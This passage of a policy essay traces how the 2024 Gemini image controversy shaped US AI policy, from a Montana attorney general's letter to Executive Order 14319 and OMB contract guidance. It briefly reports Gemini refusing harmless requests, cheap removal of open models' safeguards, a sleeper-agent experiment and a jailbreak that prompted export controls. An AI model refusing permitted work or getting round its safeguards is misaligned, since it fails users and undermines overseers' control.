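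Competition can also lead responsible companies to loosen their own restrictions. The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* reports that Sergey Brin, two years into the Gemini programme, told hundreds of Google DeepMind employees that the race to AGI was on and that they should stop making over-protective products. Mowshowitz would probably have welcomed some of this, since he had complained about pointless refusals himself. But "nanny" is as vague as "woke", and a manager in a hurry could apply it to a filter that blocks a goldfish advertisement or to one that blocks advice on growing a pathogen.

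### Safety as a route to censorship

Some opponents of AI regulation had connected safety with censorship well before the Gemini controversy. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, did so in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, people who feared that AI would kill everyone had used the term "AI safety", and people worried about harm to society had come to use "AI alignment". He wrote that the first group was so frustrated that it now wanted to say "AI notkilleveryoneism".

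Andreessen rejected both groups' conclusions. He thought the fear of extinction was a category error, because software isn't alive and doesn't want anything. His argument about harm to society drew on the history of social media. He accepted that every platform has to ban some material, such as child pornography, but wrote that once a system for restricting speech exists, government agencies and activists will demand that it cover more and more. He expected the same people to make the same demands of AI in the name of alignment.

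This argument is better than one that confuses the two fields, because it could hold even if safety researchers have no interest in policing speech. Others might still use the researchers' rules to police it. Gemini illustrates only part of his argument, because as far as anyone has shown, Google chose its own restrictions. The case shows how far a company may go in policing its model's output without being ordered to, but not that a law against dangerous AI would grow into a speech code.

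Mowshowitz was much harsher about the effective accelerationists. He accused them of deliberately confusing safety with ethics, "in very clear bad faith", and pointed to examples in the replies to Yishan Wong's thread about Gemini. He admitted that the confusion was much older than their movement and had ordinary corporate causes. Some accelerationists may have believed what they wrote. Gemini had just described their movement as a violent ideology, which Mowshowitz himself called outrageous nonsense, and they could easily have blamed the people who talked most about AI safety.

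Mike Solana wrote that when a company is building a machine that might become a god, it is a problem if the machine finds the mere presence of white people alarming. Mowshowitz wondered why the prospect of building such a machine hadn't already alarmed Solana.

Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery that his earlier article on President Biden's executive order on AI, which had stressed the technology's benefits, was incomplete. He argued that Google and OpenAI were entitled to give their models whatever viewpoint they liked, but that a free society also needed alternatives, "and that means open source". Yann LeCun made a similar case, citing Gemini's refusal of another request, for a picture of a man in Tiananmen Square in 1989. LeCun led AI research at Meta, which was already releasing models that anyone could download and modify.

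Most safety commentators thought this was the wrong lesson. That same week, a paper by Arvind Narayanan and many co-authors listed, as the first benefit of such open models, that they spread the power to decide what behaviour is acceptable. Mowshowitz replied that they make everything acceptable. He wrote that within two days of a company publishing a popular model, people will offer a version with its restrictions removed, at a cost of a few hundred dollars in computing. Anyone who disliked Gemini's politics could switch to Claude or GPT-4 without any company having to give up control of its model.

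The claim that open models are so hard to protect is debatable. A LessWrong reader answered an earlier version of the argument by pointing to research on building in safeguards throughout a model's initial training, or removing dangerous abilities before release. The reader agreed that either approach is harder than protecting a model that stays on the company's computers.

Later tests also weaken Mowshowitz's appeal to competition, because they found that rival companies' models often lean the same way. Thompson's remedy has the same problem. Anyone can download DeepSeek V3.1, but Arctotherium found its racial preferences almost identical to GPT-5's. People with enough skill can change an open model's politics, but open models don't by themselves provide much variety. They also depend on companies continuing to release them. During the Gemini controversy, the French company Mistral, known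 for its open models, launched its largest model as a closed product in partnership with Microsoft.

### Whether safety writers blamed another field to save their own

A cynic could accuse safety writers of using Gemini to support their own field while blaming another, because they can cite it as proof that alignment is hard and also say that ethicists were responsible for the embarrassing part. Mitchell and Phan, the two bias researchers who answered Gemini's critics at greatest length, didn't press this charge.

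There is still some truth in this. Mowshowitz used "ethicists" for a group of Google employees whose professional training he didn't know. Safety researchers also share responsibility for the tools. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others who worried about advanced AI helped develop RLHF, which Google used to train Gemini's chat model. If RLHF or similar training made Gemini refuse harmless requests, a technique from the alignment field was failing at a task that came largely from the ethics field.

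The usual reply is that the fields are different, and their aims do differ. An ethics researcher sees a model that draws every chief executive as a white man as a failure, even if its makers control it perfectly, whereas a safety researcher worries about a model that nobody can control, even if it treats every group alike. Their methods differ too. Mitchell's method starts with the people who will use a product, while the sleeper-agent experiment started with a model that its makers had deliberately made dangerous.

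But this distinction is hard to maintain when the question is whose values an AI should have. Responding to the complaint that the field neglects this question, one LessWrong reader said that asking "Aligned to whom?" assumes an AI will be aligned to somebody, which makes it easier to overlook an AI that serves only itself. That is a fair defence of working on control first. It doesn't address the Gemini controversy, because Google never lost control of Gemini in that sense, and most of the argument was about whose idea of a normal picture the company had adopted.

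Google moved the fields closer together in April 2024 by merging its Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind. UKTN (2024) described the aim as a more unified department that could build safety research into development. There is also a technical reason to do this. Shah told Wiblin that a company has to produce a single set of model weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred constraints, and that a change meant to improve one of them, such as safety, will have "random downstream knock-on effects" on others. Gemini's refusals may well have begun as a side effect of this kind.

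## How the controversy entered US government policy

On 28 February 2024, eight days after the complaints about Gemini began, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, wrote to Google's chief executive that the company might have broken state law. His letter, which the Montana Department of Justice (2024) published, turned the capture reading into a legal claim. Google had told consumers that it would strive to provide "high-quality and accurate information" through AI. Knudsen thought it had deliberately built Gemini to give inaccurate information when this suited the company's politics, which could make the promise deceptive under Montana's consumer protection law. Google did warn users that Gemini might be wrong, but Knudsen objected that the warnings mentioned no political purpose. He added that Google might have created a hostile workplace if it had forced employees to build a product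 that discriminated by race.

Knudsen also suspected outside pressure, on weaker grounds. He wrote that Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of Google and three other companies in May 2023, and that the White House "then issued" its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but the White House had published it in October 2022, seven months before the meeting. The Blueprint asks developers to check how their systems affect listed groups, including Black people and women but not white people or men. As evidence of Chinese pressure, he cited Gemini's refusal to provide information about the Tiananmen Square massacre and its answers casting doubt on the idea that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory. A general filter against violence could explain some of the Tiananmen refusals, and Google had listed violent pictures among the harms it guarded against.

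His questions were better than his accusations. He asked whether Gemini inserted extra terms into users' requests and how Google disclosed this, whether Google had found actual bias before it decided to alter requests, and whether system-level code blocked pictures of some races but not others. He also asked which employees had made each design choice. Full answers would have settled most of the dispute between the capture and specification readings.

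Representative Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, made a similar demand. He asked Google's parent company for all documents about "the inputs and content moderation" behind Gemini's text and pictures, including any about promoting diversity, according to Brown (2024) in *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024*. Brown, an editor at the libertarian magazine Reason, accepted Google's explanation and wanted competing chatbots, rather than the government, to deal with bias. She expected politicians to find AI answers "a rich source of inspiration".

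Jordan later sent letters to sixteen companies, including Anthropic, asking about their contacts with the Biden administration, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, took up Knudsen's idea that a biased chatbot might amount to false advertising. The Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* announced letters asking Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta whether they had trained chatbots to distort history while advertising them as neutral.

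### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office. He told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), records his four main points: the United States would keep its lead in AI, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI had to remain free from ideological bias, and the technology would help workers rather than replace them.

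Vance illustrated the point about bias with the Gemini affair, without naming Google. Image generators, he said, had tried to tell people that George Washington was black and that America's soldiers in the First World War were women. He called this ridiculous, but said the lesson was that the Trump administration would ensure that AI systems developed in America were free from ideological bias and never restricted free speech. Mannes quotes the passage in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?* and points out that it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the speech. Vance wanted little regulation, yet he promised that the government would guarantee the neutrality of every American system.

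Vance dismissed safety as excessive caution and separately complained about bias, treating Gemini's images as a form of censorship. He did not blame people who worry about extinction for them. But an audience that knew little about the field would have heard him reject both safety and bias within fifteen minutes.

### What Executive Order 14319 requires

On 23 July 2025 President Trump narrowed Vance's promise to something the government can more easily control, which is what it buys. Under the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), federal agencies may buy only large language models whose developers have followed two principles:

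- *Truth-seeking*: a model must answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideological neutrality*: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

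Agencies must write these principles into their contracts. If a vendor breaks them and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the system.

Trump also told the White House budget office to issue guidance within 120 days that allowed for technical limitations, gave vendors latitude and made suitable exceptions for national security systems. Vendors could meet the transparency requirement in the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. They would not normally have to hand over its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" the workings of products sold to the public.

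The neutrality principle depends on what developers intend, so it fits the capture reading. A company whose model got history wrong by accident might satisfy that principle but still fail the truth-seeking one, which depends on whether the answer is right.

Under the order's exception for judgements that users can see, Google could have kept a rule that varied people's ethnicity in most pictures, and defended it as neutral, if it had shown users the rule. The exception therefore addresses Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint that Gemini altered requests in secret better than it addresses Brian Chau's complaint about the purpose of the alterations.

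### What the order got wrong about Gemini

Trump justified these rules with three examples but named no products. In the first, "one major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, a clear reference to Gemini. In the second, "another AI model" refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced such images for other races. The third was the answer about misgendering and nuclear war, which spread in 2024 as an example of Gemini's politics.

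The second example closely resembles what Fox Business reporters got from Gemini in February 2024. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* says the order refers to both Gemini and Meta's image tool, Imagine, so Trump may have had two companies in mind. But two of the examples come from Gemini, and the third may too. A reader who didn't know this would think the order described three different models and therefore an industry-wide problem.

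In the order, Trump also states a cause that nobody had established, claiming that the model drew the wrong people "because it was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". "Trained" is partly right if Mike Solana's sources are correct, since they described a specially trained system that rewrote users' requests. But Imagen 2, the model that drew the pictures, apparently just followed the rewritten requests. "Prioritize" is harder to defend because it implies that Google weighed diversity against accuracy and chose diversity, whereas Google said it had failed to allow for cases in which variety was wrong. Solana reported that colleagues had warned the team, which makes Google's explanation less convincing, but ignoring a warning is different from training a model to put accuracy second.

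Trump also called diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI". A LessWrong reader had predicted this kind of loose use of "existential".

The examples also fit the rules poorly. The first two concern pictures, but the order covers large language models, which it defines as models that generate "natural-language responses to user prompts". Imagen 2 doesn't fit that definition, but the part of Gemini that rewrote requests was a language model, and so was the chatbot that refused them. In that sense the order targets the right part of the system, though nothing in it suggests that its drafters knew how the pictures were made.

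Supporters described the order as broader than it was. Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* reproduces a post by the conservative activist Christopher Rufo, who wrote that the government would no longer buy systems that "default to black George Washington". The order contains no such ban on image generators, and it leaves the budget office to suggest when agencies should apply the principles to anything other than language models.

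### From the order to contracts

Russell Vought, the budget office's director, issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. The guidance uses the word "woke" only when citing the order's title. It repeats the order's two principles almost exactly but omits "such as DEI" from the second, so the rule that agencies apply now forbids, at least on paper, slanting a model towards any ideological dogma.

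Vought required every agency to ask a vendor for four things before buying a language model:

- a policy on acceptable use,
- a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model,
- instructions for users, and
- a way to report answers that break the principles, for which an ordinary email inbox is enough.

Most AI companies already publish the first three. An agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output the company's filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes the company made to comply with a foreign government's rules. It can also ask resellers whether they added their own instructions or fine-tuning to someone else's model.

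The OMB guidance lists test results as optional, so the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstated it by reporting that vendors must measure and disclose political bias. *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, more accurately described the new rules as transparency requirements. It also advised vendors to read the new clauses carefully, which is sound advice because Vought told agencies to describe the requirements as "material" to payment. That description helps an agency end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

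The guidance applies immediately to new contracts and, where practicable, to existing ones, at the latest before an agency extends them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff in a letter that May that all new solicitations and orders for language models must include the principles. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

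Vought exempted national security systems, though he encouraged agencies to apply the rules to them anyway. He also let agencies use free open-source models without the contract terms if they check the models first. As Lawfare pointed out, the guidance specifically targets language models. For image generators, the kind of product that started the controversy, agencies need only use it "where practicable" to inform which documents they request. An agency could therefore buy an image generator with a hidden rule like Google's and never ask about it.

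### Measuring political bias

Vought gives one example of a bias test, "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". A tester might ask for one essay supporting a higher minimum wage and one opposing it, then compare how readily and how well the model writes each. Mowshowitz had informally tested Gemini in the same way.

Anthropic had published a much larger test of this kind a month before the guidance. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics and had a language model judge the answers. The test rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed 94% of the time, Grok 4 96% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%. Anthropic had an obvious conflict of interest because it was testing its own product with its own model as the judge, but two competitors scored higher.

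A test of this kind would have caught the worst of Gemini's behaviour in 2024, since requests for "a white family" and "a Black family" are an ideal pair to compare. It would have missed the images of Vikings, because their fault was inaccuracy and there is no opposite request to compare them with. A model can also score well by treating everyone equally badly, as Gemini did when users asked it to compare officials of both parties with Hitler.

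A test for even treatment can also conflict with truth-seeking. If a user asks for the case that a vaccine works and the case that it doesn't, a truthful model should answer one request more confidently than the other. The tester must then decide which subjects are political disagreements and which are matters of fact, and people with different politics will classify some subjects differently.

### Objections to the neutrality rule

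Many critics thought the second principle was impossible to apply. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-founded the AI testing group Humane Intelligence, told The Washington Post that AI free of ideological bias was "impossible to do in practice" (quoted by techyes). Her objection can be illustrated with a request for a picture of a person walking a dog. Any rule for choosing that person's race, including copying the training data, shows some groups more often than others.

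The order partly avoids this difficulty because compliance depends on what developers intentionally encoded and whether users can see it, not on absolute neutrality. But Trump's definition of DEI brings the difficulty back, because it includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that a model should not incorporate. Researchers study both, so a model must discuss them when asked factual questions about them to satisfy the first principle, and a hostile official could then accuse it of breaking the second. Vought left DEI out of his version, which makes that accusation harder to bring under the guidance, but the order's definition still stands.

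Another objection was that officials would apply the rule to only one side. The law professor Mark Lemley asked whether the government would ban Grok, which it had just bought, since xAI had deliberately engineered it to give politically charged answers. If not, he argued, the order was designed to discriminate against a viewpoint. His comments appear in aggregoctt's *Trump’s ‘anti-woke AI’ order*. Whether his test is fair depends on what the agency has bought, because much of the Pentagon's use of Grok may fall under the national security exception.

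Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the order "patently unconstitutional" and urged AI companies to fight it. He argued in a letter published by his office that the government should not use its purchasing power to push companies towards particular political views. His best-known evidence was poor. He quoted Grok's May 2025 statement that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right", but chatbots' accounts of their own training are usually unreliable. Republicans had made the same mistake with Gemini. Knudsen cited in his footnotes a post by Andrew Torba, the founder of the social network Gab, in which Gemini appeared to describe its own "internal prompt modification", though he added that this mattered only if the post was accurate.

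### Which explanation reached the White House

Trump's order adopts the capture reading almost unchanged. In it, he blames a model trained to serve a political programme, as Knudsen had blamed a company that preferred its politics to accuracy. The order barely reflects the specification reading. The closest it comes is Trump's instruction that the guidance should "account for technical limitations".

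The best-documented link between the controversy and government policy is David Sacks, an investor and podcast host who became Trump's chief adviser on AI. In February 2024, Sacks said Gemini could not give accurate answers because Google had "so programmed" it "with diversity and inclusion", according to Fortune (2025). The same claim appears in Trump's order in more official language. Fortune also reported that Sacks kept criticising woke AI for more than a year, and that the "Black George Washington" moment remained a parable among the technology industry's loudest Trump supporters. By the time of the order, Michigan Public reported, Sacks and another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had focused on policies against such episodes. Another Fortune (2025) article described the signing event as a victory lap for AI accelerationists, whom Sacks now led in Washington.

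There is no evidence of where Sacks got his explanation, and he may not have needed a source. Anyone who already disliked diversity programmes could quickly reach it after seeing Gemini's image of a Black George Washington.

Elon Musk's influence on the order is more doubtful. He did more than anyone to publicise the answer about misgendering, which became one of Trump's three examples, and he advised Trump in the first months of 2025. But he had left the government and quarrelled publicly with the president before the order appeared, and by then the answer was so widely known that the drafters could have found it without him.

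In From the New World, Chau wrote that the Biden administration's influence on Gemini might violate the Constitution, and that revealing its extent might require "legal or congressional measures". He ended with an appeal for donations to his campaign group, Alliance for the Future. The case for his influence is that Jordan's demands and Knudsen's letter resemble the measures he wanted, and that both men also suspected Biden's officials. But Knudsen did not cite Chau, who blamed Biden's 2023 executive order, and instead blamed the earlier Blueprint. Jordan had already spent more than a year investigating contacts between officials and social media companies, so he had reason to look for pressure on AI companies without Chau's suggestion.

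Knudsen's footnotes show how little the politicians relied on writers about AI. He cited CNBC, NBC News, CNN, The Verge, Benzinga, the New York Post and Fox Business for the pictures. For Gemini's written answers, he mostly used posts on X and the Daily Wire, a conservative site. He cited Ars Technica to explain that Gemini was adding hidden words to requests. He didn't cite Mowshowitz or Yishan Wong. Nor did he cite Solana, whose account of Google would have helped his case but appeared too late. Fox Business then covered his letter as an exclusive in *Montana AG claims Google Gemini has 'political bias'*, alongside a television interview with a Heritage Foundation analyst about Google's "woke" culture.

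Conservative outlets amplified the story and supplied much of the anger, but mainstream reporters documented many of the pictures. Republicans could also fit the pictures into an older complaint. Michigan Public compared the campaign against "woke AI" with the belief that social media companies wrote their content rules to silence the right. People who saw chatbots as another case of this could object to them without a theory of alignment.

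The capture reading was also much more useful to officials. On that reading, someone deliberately did something wrong, so an attorney general can ask who did it and which law they broke, and a president can refuse to buy the result. A politician who believed the specification reading would have had to tell voters that AI companies use unreliable methods, and then decide what to require instead. Wong thought the unreliable methods were the frightening part of the affair, but in 2024 they gave officials no obvious grounds for a subpoena.

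### "Woke" as a charge against Anthropic

Over the next two years, Trump and his advisers applied the word "woke" to Anthropic, whose restrictions had little to do with race or pictures. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of trying to bring in "Woke AI" and other AI regulation through Democratic states such as California. Anthropic had supported a California law that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. Sacks treated rules about catastrophes and rules about diversity as parts of the same programme.

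In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that endanger military systems. The company lost a bid to block the designation, according to a headline printed alongside *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026).

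Here Trump used "woke" to object to a supplier that wanted a say in how the government used its product, and no longer to describe anything a model says. There are nonpolitical reasons to dislike such a supplier's demand, since elected officials arguably should decide how an army fights. But the order's principles deal with truthful answers and partisan slant, and Anthropic's two conditions involve neither.

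By September 2026, Trump's allies had a more accurate insult, "doomerism". Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, described an effort to make Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the face of AI doomerism. People who use that word are knowingly attacking someone for fearing catastrophe, without having to pretend that his concern is diversity.

### Whether Gemini discredited every restriction

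Mowshowitz feared in 2024 that the public would come to see all restrictions on AI as woke, and that humanity would then lose the restrictions it needed. For about a year and a half after Trump's return to office, events seemed to prove him right. Vance dismissed safety concerns in the speech that mocked the Gemini pictures. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He talked as though the institute were part of the same problem as woke chatbots, although its work was testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities and it had done nothing to make chatbots woke.

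However, the centre kept testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Trump's order left private companies free to restrict their products. Officials probably had not come to believe that every restriction was censorship, since they went no further than changing a name and writing some contract terms.

The Trump administration changed course unevenly in 2026. In May, Trump was about to sign an order creating a government testing regime for advanced models, and executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony. He postponed it indefinitely after lobbying by Sacks, who had by then left his post, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Fortune (2026), which reported this, also found that much of Trump's own movement favoured regulating AI, including many voters who might have been expected to hate anything like woke AI. The resistance therefore came mainly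 from the industry and its allies.

Three weeks later, the administration put export controls on Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more drastic step than the testing it had just postponed. The company shut off access to both models. Mike Masnick, who writes the blog Techdirt, reported that the trigger was a jailbreak and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had tipped off the government. He was struck that investors who had accused Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models were now cheering as Trump did so.

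Two weeks later, Lutnick let companies and agencies use Mythos again because he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Zimmermann (2026) in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*. He was now judging whether a model was safe enough to release, a year after complaining about regulation in the name of national security. Combs (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, reported growing criticism as the White House sought limits on the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

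The hostility to safety persisted. Hallas (2026) explained in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that in September Trump was still dismissing many concerns about AI as fearmongering, which put him at odds with Congress and industry leaders. But he did not oppose all restrictions, since he had imposed export controls in June. The Gemini controversy did not stop officials from acting when they faced a model that was good at finding security flaws and a way around its safeguards.

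Mowshowitz was therefore right that opponents would use the word against restrictions unrelated to Gemini, as Sacks and Trump both did, but wrong to expect that it might be enough to defeat them all. It is also hard to know how much the pictures contributed. Investors wanted fewer rules and the administration wanted to stay ahead of China, so Washington would probably have resisted regulation in 2025 even if Gemini's pictures had been accurate.
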